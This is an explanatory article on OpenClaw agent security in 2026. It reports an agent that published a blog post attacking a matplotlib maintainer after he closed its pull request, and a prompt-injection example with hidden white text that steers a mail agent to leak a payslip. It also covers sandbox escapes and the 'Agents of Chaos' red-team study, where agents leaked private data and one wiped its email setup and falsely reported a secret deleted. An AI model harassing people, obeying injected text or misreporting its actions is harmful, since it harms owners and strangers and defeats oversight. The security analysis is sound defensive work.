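An owner can accept a risk to her own files, but not a risk to other people. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard expected criminals to combine hijacked agents into a botnet, a group of computers that they use to attack others. The victims might never have heard of OpenClaw.

In February, an agent apparently running on OpenClaw targeted Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library. As far as anyone knows, no outsider had hijacked the agent. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request because it looked AI-generated. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Shambaugh said the agent was trying to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. The account later posted an apology, but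 Willison reported on 12 February that it was still active across other open-source projects.

Nobody had established how independently the agent acted. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but noted that an owner could easily have told it to. If the owner gave the order, this was ordinary harassment with a new tool. If not, the owner had failed to supervise the agent, and Steinberger's advice to use a private network and let only one person talk to the agent would not have helped, because no attacker was involved. Shambaugh did not know who the owner was, and asked them to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, so that the two of them could work out what had gone wrong.

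Steinberger does not appear to have commented on the case. He had told people who wanted Moltbook shut down that his technology made it much simpler to build, but that anyone could have built it with other tools. He could say the same here, since Claude Code could also have written the blog post. That argument would not settle who should answer to Shambaugh when the agent's owner cannot be found.

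## Limits on what agents may do, March to December 2026

By April 2026 Steinberger had been at OpenAI for about two months, and security reports were reaching OpenClaw faster than its volunteers could handle them. He described the problem that month in "State of the Claw", a talk at the AI Engineer Europe conference. AI Engineer's summary of the talk relies on an automatically generated transcript, so it is more reliable for his figures and arguments than for his exact words.

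### Advisories and severity scores

A security advisory is a formal report of a vulnerability, usually with a severity score. Steinberger said OpenClaw had received 1,142 of them, about 16.6 a day, and that 99 were rated critical. The project had closed about 60% and published roughly 469. The daily average implies they arrived over about ten weeks. *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, another summary of the talk, puts the rate for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, at eight or nine a day.

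Steinberger believed that AI tools had written many of the reports. Maintainers still had to read each one carefully, because he did not trust an agent to settle every case. Few reporters sent a useful fix, and a rushed one could break the product. According to the notes in *Peter Steinberger — State of the Claw*, he had become suspicious of the reports whose senders most stressed how critical they were.

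Going by his own figures, about two in five of the reports were probably genuine, since maintainers normally publish an advisory once they accept that a flaw exists. The project had not finished dealing with many of the others.

Steinberger objected mainly to the severity scores, which run from 0 to 10 under a system called CVSS. OpenClaw lets a device such as an iPhone connect with reduced permissions, for example to read information but not change anything. One advisory, scored 10, described how such a device could raise its own permissions. Steinberger replied that almost all users had either full access to the gateway or none. A phone with full access gains nothing from the flaw, and a stranger with no access cannot use it. The iPhone app had not shipped, according to *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*.

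An OpenClaw advisory from February supports his general point. It concerned a flaw that could let one agent session read other sessions' transcripts. OSV's *GHSA 6hf3 mhgc cm65*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the practical risk as generally low for an owner with a single agent. But where several people who did not fully trust one another shared an installation, the flaw could expose their conversations, so a single score cannot describe both situations well.

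The argument does not address how many people are in each situation. A flaw may be harmless in the recommended setup, but the February scans had found tens of thousands of control panels on the public internet, so many owners were not using that setup. The ways people use the software also change. Four months after the talk, OpenClaw added role-based permissions, which give members of a team different levels of access. A flaw that turns partial access into full access matters far more to a company with 50 employees on one gateway than to the users Steinberger had in mind.

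He took some other threats more seriously, including two that do not depend on how carefully an owner has configured the gateway. Attackers, probably linked to North Korea, had distributed fake packages under the name GhostClaw that could install a rootkit, malware that hides deep in the operating system. OpenClaw was also exposed when someone compromised Axios, a networking library it used indirectly through its integration with Microsoft Teams or Slack.

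### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In the talk, Steinberger said that all powerful agents share the risk Willison had described in October 2025, that of combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. In February, Steinberger had defended OpenClaw by comparing it to coding agents in permission-skipping mode. Willison's description gives a better reason for that comparison, because both kinds of agent can combine all three elements.

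Suppose a man looking for a flat lets his agent answer the replies to his advertisement. His mailbox also contains his payslips. One reply contains an instruction to the agent, hidden in white text on a white background, to send the man's latest payslip to the sender. If the agent follows the instruction, a stranger learns his salary, his employer and perhaps his bank details.

He could prevent this by giving the agent a separate mailbox that contains only the replies. The agent might still obey the hidden line, but it would have no payslip to send. But when a real landlord asked for proof of income, he would have to attach the payslip himself.

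He could instead let the agent read mail only from people he already knows. It would then never read the hidden line, but it would also miss the replies from landlords, which are the reason he wanted help.

Or he could let the agent write drafts but not send them. The payslip would stay in the mailbox unless he sent it himself, so he would have to check every draft and its attachments, and the delay might lose him a flat. He would also have to block the agent's access to the web, because an agent can leak information by putting it into the address of a page it requests.

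Each of these choices stops the leak, but none makes the agent safe in general. An agent that cannot send anything can still delete the mailbox, and it can do damage even without an attacker. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists failures in the model's reasoning, alongside prompt injection and malicious skills, as possible causes of unintended operations on the owner's computer.

### Steinberger's rules

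Steinberger recommended that a personal agent take instructions only from its owner. He wanted an agent in a group chat to run in a sandbox, and a team's agent to have access only to information the team is allowed to see.

The rule for teams is the most dependable because it works even when someone fools the model. If the agent has never seen the salary list, a colleague can't trick it into revealing the list. The sandbox also limits the damage without relying on the model's judgment, but it isn't completely reliable. When Steinberger tested NVIDIA's NemoClaw with OpenAI's Codex Security, it found several ways out of the sandbox within half an hour. According to the notes on the talk, he used internal OpenAI models with fewer restrictions, so an ordinary attacker might have needed longer.

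Making an agent obey only its owner is harder. Software can check who sent a chat message. By default, a stranger who sends OpenClaw's agent a direct message must wait for the owner to approve a pairing request, according to the project's README (the introduction to its code) from late August. But checking the sender cannot separate an instruction from ordinary text inside an email that the owner has asked the agent to read. OpenClaw began labelling web content as untrusted by default in February, according to NewReleases' *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.12*. The label helps a strong model, but only if the model acts on it.

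In the questions after the talk, Steinberger discussed giving an agent system more privileges as trust builds up over time, though he did not present this as a finished solution. People treat new employees this way, and it would be an improvement on granting every privilege on the first day. It would work less well against attackers. An agent that has handled email for six months without trouble may never have received a well-made attack, and a stranger who wants the agent's trust can behave well until the agent has more privileges. An owner who switches to another model, as OpenClaw encourages, would also have to decide how much the old model's good record still counts.

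### "Agents of Chaos"

Steinberger complained that some companies and universities were spreading fear about OpenClaw, and he singled out *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). In that study, six OpenClaw agents had their own email accounts, memory and access to Discord, where they could talk to their owners and other people. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server, where it could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and rewrite its own instructions. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

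The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as the request did not look harmful. One researcher invented an urgent problem and got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details.

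Other failures came from clumsy attempts to help. A researcher told an agent a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting mail, so after the researcher approved a more drastic step, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the email software. In another test, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days.

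The agents resisted some attacks, including a request to help fake an email's sender. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of what could go wrong and did not try to estimate how often problems would occur.

Shapira and colleagues also found a limit that the owner had not chosen. When a researcher asked an agent running on Kimi about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, its answer broke off with an unknown error. The same happened when it was asked about research on censorship in language models. The researchers attribute the failures to the model's provider. An owner who keeps the agent's memory on her own hardware may still be unable to see or remove such a restriction.

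According to AI Engineer, Steinberger complained that the paper ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations. He also said that critical reports left out the administrator rights to make a better story. If he meant the paper, he was wrong, because Shapira and colleagues describe the unrestricted commands and administrator rights in their account of the setup. Steinberger reasonably wanted security tests to disclose such assumptions, as the paper does.

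Steinberger was largely right about the recommendations. Shapira and colleagues put agents with unrestricted tools into conversations with people who were not the agents' owners, which he warns against in his rules. But their setup was careful in one respect. As they point out, their virtual machines kept the agents away from anyone's own computer, where OpenClaw can by default reach all the files and credentials. Steinberger himself had put an agent with no sandbox on a public Discord server in January.

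His recommendations would have prevented some of the failures but not others. A sandbox and ordinary user rights would have limited what the agents could do to their machines. The email leaks required only that an agent could read mail and answer people, which is largely what personal agents are for. A strict list of permitted contacts would have blocked the researchers, along with anyone else the owner had not met. Telling an agent to obey only its owner helps little if, as the paper found, agents often fail to do so. The complaint is a good reason not to use the paper to estimate how often well-configured agents fail, but it does not account for the leaks.

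### Code review and OpenClaw 2.0

In May, Steinberger described a more practical response to the advisories. His team ran OpenAI's Codex on every commit (a saved change to the code) to look for security problems, which he thought people missed far too easily. It also searched the existing code for vulnerabilities with Codex Security and a tool from Vercel. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reported 7.6 million requests to OpenAI's models in 30 days for all the project's automated work.

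Some of the month's fixes concerned the limits he had talked about in April. NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.5.12-beta.5* lists several with an "AI" tag. One tightened how OpenClaw checked a chat message's sender against the owner's list of permitted people. Another required administrator permission to manage the access tokens of connected devices. His example of an overrated flaw involved a similar kind of boundary, which the project was evidently still willing to strengthen. The tag does not show whether the automatic review found these problems or an AI tool only helped to fix them.

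This kind of review works well for finding a missing permission check. It cannot remove risks that come from abilities the agent is meant to have, because an agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email may be running code with no mistakes.

OpenClaw 2.0 followed on 30 August, after nearly seven weeks without a release. The project's announcement, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), counted more than 16,000 proposed changes from 933 contributors. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) described a shift from individual users towards teams, with stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions and records that a company can audit.

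According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes, an approval now applies only to the exact command, session and person it was given for. An agent with approval to delete one folder therefore cannot use that approval to delete another. If an owner removes a device, its access ends. These changes are useful, but they cannot make people read a request before approving it, and Alpert had admitted that she usually just pressed the button.

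The new version can also send a protected credential, such as the kind of key Steinberger's agent used in Marrakesh, to a supported service without showing it to the model. An attacker therefore cannot trick the model into revealing the key, but might still persuade the agent to use the service that the key unlocks. The protection does not cover keys that the owner has left in ordinary files.

The most important default did not change. According to the late August README, tools in the owner's main session run directly on the computer unless the owner sets up a sandbox. The README also includes sound advice to treat incoming messages as untrusted and to read the security guide before connecting other people, but this protects only the owners who follow it.

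The announcement was mostly about convenience. In one of Rudolph's examples, a user's brother messages to ask which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find the receipt in the email account and send the answer, and "The Claw just does it." This task involves private data, a mailbox full of text from strangers and a way to send information out.

Rudolph also said that OpenClaw's own team had wanted to hand work to one another without losing the agent's context. Shared cloud sessions now let them do this. This complicates Steinberger's rule about team agents, because a personal session may include things the team should not see. The owner has to check for these before sharing the session, and role-based permissions will not help if the private details are already in the conversation.

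### Steinberger's position after February

Steinberger spoke about agents again in October, at the Cloudflare Connect conference. ClawBeat's summary of InfoWorld's report covers his spending and his question about moving work to the cloud, but includes nothing from him about which data an agent should be able to access. The April rules are therefore better to compare with his February interviews.

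Steinberger had become more permissive about who may talk to an agent. In February he wanted owners to keep the agent on a private network and let nobody else speak to it. By April he accepted group and team agents, provided that a sandbox or limits on what they knew would contain any damage. The later position was more realistic, since people were already putting agents in group chats and companies wanted to share them.

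Steinberger's views on responsibility for mistakes had changed less. In February he had come to think that he should support uses he had not intended and keep people from hurting themselves, but in April he again objected to critics who ignored the recommended setup. The August changes to approvals and credentials fit the February view better, because they protect people who have never read the recommendations.

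His view of prompt injection was much the same. He still wanted researchers to send fixes with their reports, but now engineers from NVIDIA and other companies helped with the work, and by May so did a large number of coding agents.

In February, Steinberger promised to make OpenClaw easier to install only once it was safe enough for his mother. Of his statements that month, this is the hardest to reconcile with the later software. Version 2.0 began as an effort to simplify installation, and newcomers can now use an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription and finish the setup by talking to the agent, without knowing what a terminal is. However, they still have to know to turn on the sandbox.
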